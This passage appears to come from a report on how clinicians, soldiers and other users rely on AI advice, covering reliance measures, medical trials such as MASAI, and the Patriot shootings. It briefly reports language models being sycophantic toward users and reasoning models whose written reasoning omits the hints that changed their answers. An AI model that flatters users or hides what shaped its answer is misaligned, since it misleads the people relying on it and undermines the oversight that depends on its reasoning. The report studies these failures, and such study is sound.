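People are also too easily reassured when a machine agrees with them. In the trivia tournament, when one agent confirmed a team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt the correct answer available from the other agent 64.5 per cent of the time. Language models make this worse because they tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a model more when it flattered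 them. The participants were discussing personal conflicts, but a doctor who types "this looks like pneumonia, doesn't it?" runs a similar risk. She would get a better second opinion if she asked without suggesting a diagnosis.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a doctor could easily read this as a record of how the model reached its diagnosis. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

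Written reasoning can be useful even when it is not faithful in this sense. If a model writes that there is fluid at the base of the left lung, the doctor can look for it on the scan, whatever led the model to its diagnosis. But she can't tell from the written reasoning whether something else also influenced the answer, such as a diagnosis suggested in the referral letter.

### Explanations for people who know the system

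Wood warns that a wrong explanation may damage trust in a system more than no explanation would. Users of a system that explains nothing know they have to judge some things for themselves, but a system that explains everything will sometimes give explanations its users recognise as wrong.

In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased model's explanations pointed to irrelevant features, but the clinicians' accuracy still suffered. Losing trust in that model would have helped them, as it helped the law students who saw that the bail model used race. Wood's warning matters more for a good system with poor explanations, which could lead people to reject sound advice.

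Wood also accepts that explanations may help a handler, his term for a person trained with a system who decides when to let it act. A radiologist who has seen the heat map highlight the edge of the image in dozens of false alarms might quickly recognise another. But Wood adds that explanations could give handlers a false sense of security and dull their instincts, and that only research on real teams can settle the question.

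The trivia teams did get better at choosing between their two agents when the agents disagreed, with the share of correct choices rising from 27.1 to 75.0 per cent over the tournament. But they were also learning which agents tended to be right, so the explanations may have contributed little to the improvement. The clinicians who saw the biased model worked through only nine cases each, which is hardly enough to learn how a system tends to behave.

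## How much reliance is right, and how is it measured?

A radiologist whose software marks a mammogram "clear" can accept the mark and send the woman home, or recall her for tests. Let *q* be the probability that the mark is right, Cₘ the cost of a missed cancer and Cᵣ the cost of recalling a healthy woman. If the radiologist accepts the mark, her expected cost is (1 − *q*)Cₘ. If she recalls the woman, it is *q*Cᵣ. Accepting is better when (1 − *q*)Cₘ is less than *q*Cᵣ, which works out as

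*q* > Cₘ / (Cₘ + Cᵣ).

If the clinic considers a missed cancer 99 times as bad as a needless recall, *q* must exceed 0.99. (With the ratio of 49 to 1 used earlier, the threshold would be 0.98.) In the invented screening programme, a clear mark is right about 99.93 per cent of the time, so she should accept it. But if clear marks on dense tissue are right only 98.5 per cent of the time, she should not accept those, because 98.5 per cent is below the 99 per cent threshold.

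The formula works only if both costs are measured from the same starting point, and this is easy to get wrong. Canal and colleagues describe a player who can keep $20 or give it up to open a box that holds either $100 or nothing. They calculate that she should open the box if a well-calibrated AI is more than 25 per cent confident that the money is there. The right threshold is 20 per cent, because she ends up with $100 or nothing if she opens the box and $20 if she doesn't. They subtracted the $20 from the prize but not from the other outcomes.

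### When a second look is worth the trouble

The radiologist can also read the image herself. Suppose a needless recall counts as a loss of 1, reading the image counts as a loss of 0.02, and she finds half of the cancers that the software misses. For a dense image with *q* at 98.5 per cent, the expected loss is 1.49 if she accepts the mark and 0.99 if she recalls the woman. If she reads the image, the expected loss is 0.02 plus the risk that she misses the cancer too, which comes to 0.76, so she should read it.

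In general, checking the mark is better than accepting it if the check costs less than (1 − *q*)*d*Cₘ, where *d*, the catch rate, is the share of the software's misses that the person finds. With these numbers, she should accept a mark without a reading only if *q* is above about 99.96 per cent, and recall the woman without one only if *q* is below about 98.1 per cent.

The software clears 8,952 of the 10,000 women, and six of them have cancer. Reading all those images is as burdensome as 179 needless recalls, but it finds three of the cancers, a benefit equal to avoiding 297 needless recalls. Reading them is therefore worthwhile, but that could easily change. If she also recalls 2 per cent of the healthy women whose images she reads, the burden doubles to 358 and the clinic would do better to leave the images unread. The same is true if she has become so used to agreeing with the software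 that she finds only one in five of its misses, because the benefit then falls to 119.

A clinic that requires a person to check every mark the software makes needs to know how often that person catches the software's mistakes. Her results when she reads alone are a poor guide, because she and the software may miss the same faint tumours. The clinic could estimate the rate by mixing old images that the software wrongly cleared into the ones she checks.

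### Two measures and a hundred cases

To find out whether people rely on AI correctly, researchers have to separate the effect of the advice from what people would have done without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They define two measures:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person adopted the correct advice.
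- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

Suppose a radiologist and her software each judge 100 images, on which she is right 80 times and the software 90 times.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Right after advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 74 | 74 |
| Only the AI right | 16 | 12 |
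| Only the person right | 6 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 88 |

She adopted 12 of 16 correct suggestions (75 per cent) and rejected 2 of 6 wrong ones (33 per cent). The team scored 88, which is better than her 80 alone but worse than the software's 90. If she had relied on the software perfectly, they would have scored 96. The team beats the software only if she corrects more of its errors than she adds by rejecting its correct advice, and here she corrected two and added four.

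If only her final answers had been recorded, she would seem to have followed correct advice in 86 of 90 cases and wrong advice in 8 of 10. The first figure overstates how often good advice helped her, because she already had the right answer in 74 of those cases. The second overstates how often bad advice misled her, because she had made the same mistake in four of the eight before she saw any advice.

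The table assumes that if the person and the AI are both wrong at first, the team's final answer is wrong too. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team choosing among several answers may instead settle on a correct one that neither party proposed. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, teams found the right answer in 5.5 per cent of cases where neither the people nor the AI had it at first.

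The measures need a lot of data because they use only the disagreements. Two out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent, and the radiologist would have to read about 1,700 images to collect 100 such cases. The measures also count all errors equally. Rejecting the four correct suggestions could have led to four needless recalls or four missed cancers, and by the clinic's own weighting a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a needless recall.

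Researchers should report both how often people adopt correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice, because one can rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples adopted more correct advice than people who saw explanations without them, but they resisted less wrong advice. A combined score can hide such a trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, so they had not become better at spotting errors.

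Asking people for a first answer also changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. People may stick to an answer they have committed themselves to, or study the case more carefully. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes adopted only 30 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that asking for that answer was part of the reason. A radiologist who normally sees the mark and the image together might follow the mark much more often.

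*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty had participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, and twenty used laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. The measures are sound enough to use with professionals, but most of the results so far come from people with little at stake.

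Neither measure works if nobody sees the advice, as when a clinic lets its software file clear images unread. The trivia tournament studied that kind of reliance by letting AI agents answer by themselves in one part of the game. A team could mute an agent that it expected to lose points. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, and these teams captured 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But Gor and colleagues judged that 73 per cent of the muting decisions came after the best moment, by which time the agent may already have lost points.

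### Following the machine in the wrong cases

A person can be right to rely on advice that turns out to be wrong, so counting every such case as a mistake is a little unfair. If an AI's marks on images are right 99.9 per cent of the time, a radiologist who accepts one has decided well, even if that mark is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. They then divide a person's losses into those caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and those caused by following it in the wrong cases.

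The radiologist in the example disagreed with her software 22 times. She went with it in 16 of those cases, rightly in 12 and wrongly in 4. The software was right in 16 of the 22, so she followed it as often as a perfect judge would have. She lost all eight points by choosing the wrong cases, following the software four times when it was wrong and overruling it four times when it was right. Someone who followed it in 16 of the 22 cases, chosen at random, would score just over 87 on average, so her judgement about when to follow the software gained her less than one point.

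If nothing on the screen distinguished the 16 cases where the software was right from the 6 where it was wrong, her best policy was to follow it in all 22 and score 90. In that case she followed it too rarely, and the clinic could help by telling her how accurate the software is. If all six errors were on dense tissue, telling her that would help more.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law school questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which teams had beaten both the people alone and the AI alone. The teams achieved only a small part of the possible gain. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but almost all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because Guo's team estimated the ideal from the same answers they used to test it, which makes the ideal look too good. They report that a more cautious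 estimate led to the same conclusions.

In another experiment they reanalysed, also on fake hotel reviews, even the ideal decision-maker would barely have beaten the AI alone, so participants could hardly have done so whatever explanations they saw. It is worth checking for this limit before blaming users for a disappointing result.

If the main problem is telling good advice from bad, a system should help most when its confidence shows which is which. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) supports this. It compared AIs that were each correct 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often people working with the AI did better than either the AI alone or they themselves alone.

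### Do people and AI do better together?

In the hundred cases, the team does better than the person alone but not better than the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average in the meta-analysis described earlier. Their 370 comparisons also show how much the result depends on the task and on whether the person or the machine is better alone. The effects below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

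| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when people are better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – when the AI is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

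The gain in creative tasks could be zero, since it is based on only 34 comparisons. Reading a mammogram and confirming a target both involve choosing among fixed options, so the row with the worse result applies to them.

The largest difference is between the last two rows. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with a study that used the same design for different tasks, each with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro's team suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

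That is plausible, but part of the difference would appear even if people had no such skill. Someone who ignored the AI would match the better of the two when that was her, and fall short when it was the AI. But ignoring the AI can't explain the 90 per cent on the birds, which people could reach only by taking some of its advice and rejecting the rest.

Apart from the wide variation between experiments, there are good reasons not to read the average as a verdict on teams in general:

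- In more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start.
- Vaccaro's team left out tasks that people or AI cannot do alone, although a team might be most useful there.
- The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly unfair when they are close, because the one with the higher score may have won partly by luck.

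The results may also depend on when researchers ran the experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But the losses may not be disappearing as AI improves, because the successor study, *AutoAnalysis*, found its shortfall in experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces that shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20 standard deviations.

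The two analyses disagree about explanations. The first found that neither explanations nor confidence figures significantly affected team performance. In the second, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, and teams did better when people and AI divided the work. These are correlations, and the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. AI agents also did the searching, reading and extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, and its human authors checked only 30 papers at each step. The shortfall is the more believable finding because people had already found it by hand.

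### What a trust score can show

A questionnaire is much cheaper than an experiment with hundreds of disagreements. Schemmer and colleagues also had people rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, which suggests that the four measure a single attitude, though consistent answers can still be wrong. Malle and Ullman's longer questionnaire separates trust in a machine's performance from trust in its morals.

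The scores predict behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a scale of trust and willingness to rely correlated at 0.425 with how readily they followed the AI's advice, so they accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Behaviour can also change without a corresponding change in scores. In Schemmer's experiment, explanations raised the adoption of correct advice from 30 to 39 per cent, but the average trust score was 4.45 without them and 4.40 with them.

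A high score would not be evidence of appropriate trust even if it predicted reliance perfectly. The same experiment found that people with higher scores adopted more of the correct advice but rejected less of the wrong advice. Both associations were weak, but we should expect them if trust mostly makes people agree with the AI more, whether or not it is right. Raees and Papangelis likewise conclude from their review that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

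A questionnaire measures how much a person trusts a system, but not whether that trust matches what the system can do. Suppose two radiologists both rate their trust in their software at 6 out of 7, but the software finds 90 per cent of cancers on one clinic's scanner and 60 per cent on the other's. At least one of them trusts it too much or too little. Likewise, a vendor who reports that users' trust rose from 4 to 6 has not shown that the software or users' judgement of it improved.

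It would be more useful to ask the radiologist something the clinic can check, such as how many of 100 cancers the software would flag in dense tissue and how many in ordinary tissue. If she says 90 for both, but the clinic's records show 70 for dense tissue and 92 for ordinary tissue, she trusts the software too much on dense tissue.

Trust questionnaires are still useful because behaviour alone doesn't show why people rely on a system. If a clinician relies heavily on a system but reports little trust in it, as the radiologist would after her clinic cut her reading time, the clinic should check the clinician's workload before paying for better explanations.

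## Do clinicians rely on AI when they should?

Experiments with written cases and stored images suggest that doctors both follow bad AI advice and reject good advice. They often seem no better at telling the two apart than the laypeople in most experiments on reliance, even though they know far more about their cases and have to answer for the results. Evidence from real patients is scarcer, but it includes a large Swedish screening trial in which radiologists found more cancers with AI and did much less reading.

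### Following wrong advice

Radiologists grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The product was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists chose the correct grade:

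| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect could be quite different in a real clinic. A radiologist who worked for months with software that was wrong 30 per cent of the time would probably learn to doubt it, but she would have less reason to stay alert if errors were much rarer.

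*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' judgements of 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called scans with false AI flags unremarkable 63 per cent of the time without the AI, but only 23 per cent of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63 per cent of the time in both conditions. Each group made only 30 such readings with the AI, which is too few to show that experts are immune to this effect.

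A doctor can also read an image correctly and still act on wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainees in breast imaging saw AI risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. When the trainees graded an image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their plan for the patient to fit the estimate in 19.4 per cent of cases, which their grades alone would not have shown.

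Errors by language models appear in fluent prose, which may make them harder to spot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

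The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups had the same advice on three of the cases. If those cases contributed nothing to the difference, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

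A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 physicians with AI training, using a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on scores from three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

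That result is promising for a cheap safeguard. But other models may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones, since they might all make the same natural errors. Because the researchers chose how many errors to plant, neither trial shows how often these models mislead doctors in ordinary use.

### Ignoring right advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found the opposite problem in an experiment with professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. According to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked how far the AI's evidence overlapped with their own.

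To illustrate the second mistake, suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 9, or 36 per cent. Then the AI reports pneumonia too. If it had separate evidence of the same strength, the odds would rise to 25 to 9, or 74 per cent. But if it is only responding to the same shadow, the chance is still 36 per cent, and a radiologist who raises it to 74 per cent has counted the shadow twice. Telling radiologists to give the AI more weight would correct their first mistake but could make this one worse.

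Doctors can make many avoidable errors by overruling a good system. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its recommendation in 79 per cent of those cases, and when they did, they were right 96 per cent of the time. When they rejected it, they were right only 32 per cent of the time. Professors rejected the advice more often than junior doctors, but even they were right in only 11 of 26 such cases.

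*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with a similar result on written cases. Fifty physicians had an hour for up to six cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources scored a median of 76 per cent, not significantly different from the 74 per cent scored by those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

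The physicians got little out of the model, but not necessarily because they distrusted it; some may not have known what to ask it. The graders gave points for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model can do without tiring. Its 16-point lead may therefore overstate how much better it was at finding the disease.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether a different way of working with AI would help. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 other clinicians. Their customised GPT-4 compared its analysis with the clinician's, pointed out where the two differed and invited discussion. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. The model alone scored 87 per cent, which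 was not significantly different from either group that used it.

Everett's team credit the gain to this design because the model alone did about as well as in the earlier trial. That seems plausible, but the 75 per cent comes from the first answers of the clinicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so some of their improvement may come from having a second look. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps also fell in 8 per cent of cases after they consulted the AI.

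More recent products don't always help either. The ALLIANCE trial, released in 2026 before peer review, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that 82 physicians from seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases unaided, then tried again with either Prof. Valmed or ordinary search tools. Accuracy rose from 22.2 to 33.3 per cent with the AI and from 23.3 to 35.0 per cent with the search tools. The physicians with the AI took 94 seconds per case, and the others took 206.

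Prof. Valmed's low accuracy may partly explain what looks like another failure of collaboration. The tool alone was also right in just 33.3 per cent of cases, according to ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease*, so physicians who always adopted its first choice would have done no better. It included the right diagnosis among its three suggestions 47.6 per cent of the time, so they could have gained something by choosing well from the list.

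Medical students did better in an earlier rheumatology trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues. Students using a language model were more accurate than both students using conventional resources and the model alone. They also took much longer, averaging 505 seconds per case against 287. The two trials differed in too many ways to show that the extra time explains the better result, but a team is unlikely to outperform its AI if the person has no time to question it.

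### One reader or two

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women, half to this double reading and half to AI-supported screening. The women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

The software scored each examination's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. According to the trial's first report, by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier examinations. If a tenth of examinations score 10, every 100 examinations take 110 readings, 45 per cent fewer than the 200 needed when two radiologists read each one. The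 actual reduction was 44 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

Radiologists in the AI-supported group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, an increase of 29 per cent, without causing more false alarms.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that women benefit, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one, and which include tumours that radiologists missed. HealthDay (2026) reports final rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

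ecancer describes this as a 12 per cent reduction. But the rates correspond to only about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, so the true effect could be anything from a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The trial's aim was to show that the new procedure was not appreciably worse than double reading, and it did. The evidence that the procedure detects more is firmer. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, the others 73.8 per cent, and epocrates reports that both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer.

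The AI-supported group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer found afterwards. Some of the extra tumours might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that invasive interval cancers were 16 per cent less frequent with AI support, which is encouraging, although this comparison rests on even fewer women.

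MASAI is much better evidence than any of the reader studies, because real women's diagnoses depended on the results. But it tested one version of one program in one country. The reduction in work also depends on how many radiologists currently read each mammogram. Where only one does, as in much of the United States, giving the riskiest tenth a second reader would add work. The trial also tested the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how well individual radiologists judged when to follow the software's marks.

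### What changes with time

In most experiments, doctors use an AI tool for about an hour. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as an American hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year only 12 per cent.

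The radiologists may have learned that the software's flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. The rejection rate alone can't show which, because nobody knows for certain which flagged patients had a clot. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others hardly any. Unless their patients were very different, some of them must have relied on the software too much or too little.

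When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not found and the patient had another scan within 30 days, 54 per cent of these later scans showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the software. This suggests that many of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment can also dissolve a clot within weeks, and doctors don't choose patients for a second scan at random.

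A doctor who gets used to AI may also do worse without it. Software for colonoscopy marks possible growths on the live video of the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced such software and some in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

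Romańczyk told *Fortune* (Rogelberg, 2025) that the result surprised him, and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly responsible. The study can't establish that, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The analysis accounted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in other ways, or the doctors may have been busier. According to Scimex, the researchers acknowledge the limits of an observational study.

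Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for a doctor to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They might have looked less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing out growths, in which case their results could recover soon after they stopped using it. Researchers could check this by following the same doctors for some months without AI. The missed growths matter just as much for the patients examined without AI, whichever explanation is right.

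Other evidence is more reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets a study by Okumura and colleagues as a sign that doctors can learn from colonoscopy software over time. Trials have also found that doctors detect more adenomas while the software is on. A hospital where the software is always available could therefore benefit overall but still have a problem when it fails.

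### Why some arrangements work better

The radiologists in Agarwal's study had to combine their own estimate for each patient with the AI's, and they did it badly. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist using AI. MASAI avoided much of this difficulty by using the software's score mainly to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. If the software gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist still read the mammogram, instead of two. The radiologists also saw the software's score and marks, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from dividing the work.

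Sorting the images changes how often each radiologist sees cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a reading list with an unusually high share of cancers may shift a radiologist's threshold without her noticing. In the invented screening programme, cancer is about nine times as common among the women the software flags as among all those screened, and about one-ninth as common among those it clears. After a morning with the flagged images, a radiologist might start recalling women she otherwise wouldn't. If she read the cleared images, she could go for weeks without seeing a tumour and might then miss one when it appeared.

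The order in which doctor and AI give their opinions had less effect than one might expect. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals, people who committed to their own answer first copied fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions. But in Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. That AI was better than the unaided clinicians, so those who saw its opinion first may have scored higher simply because they agreed with it more. A weaker AI could easily reverse the result.

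Clinicians can also influence the AI. When they went first in that trial, the AI received their answers, and its supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first.

Training in AI didn't prevent the errors in Qazi's trial, but because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which reviews earlier trials, suggests that physicians may gain more from language models after such training. Noticing a model's bad answers is a different skill from getting good ones, and it may depend more on medical knowledge, as the results for experienced radiologists suggest.

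*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn from seeing how their patients fare. The online study included 223 people who said they were physicians. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

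In the first experiment, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, since 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

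The averages suggest how this could happen. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients with the favourable label, "highly sensitive", of whom 19 recovered, and 17 with the other label, of whom 12 recovered. The two groups recovered at the same rate, but 19 successes make a stronger impression than 12. The physician also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to show what would have happened without the drug.

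Vinas and colleagues admit that trusting the labels may have been sensible, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them that the AI was untested. Real doctors also have the patient's history, but they usually get slower and patchier feedback than these physicians did. A radiologist may not learn for two years that she missed a tumour, if she learns at all, and following the software's advice can hide the evidence that it was wrong. A hospital could help by collecting outcomes and showing its doctors how patients with each label fared with and without treatment.

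## Do soldiers and commanders rely on AI when they should?

Armies seldom find out whether they were right to act on a machine's output as clearly as a hospital can by comparing its reading of a mammogram with a later diagnosis. The US Army did in 2003, when its Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Investigators worked out what the crews had seen and how long they had to decide. Evidence about newer systems comes from experiments with people who were in no danger and from wars whose details are mostly secret.

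### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator approves the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer of a Patriot missile battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

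The British inquiry found many causes. Programmers had based the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on missiles used worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The jet's encrypted IFF had a fault that its pilots didn't know about. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see what other units knew about nearby aircraft. If the battery crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

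US Central Command found no negligence by the crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That seems fair, given what was on their screen. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms, so they had little reason to doubt the screen.

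In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on vigilance among Patriot crews, describes how commanders then tried to add a safeguard. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired. The interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet with its own seeker and killed the pilot.

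The officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight, but Hawley considers a reprimand unwarranted. Thomas Ricks reported in a newspaper article, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, that investigators traced the shooting to operators at two batteries.

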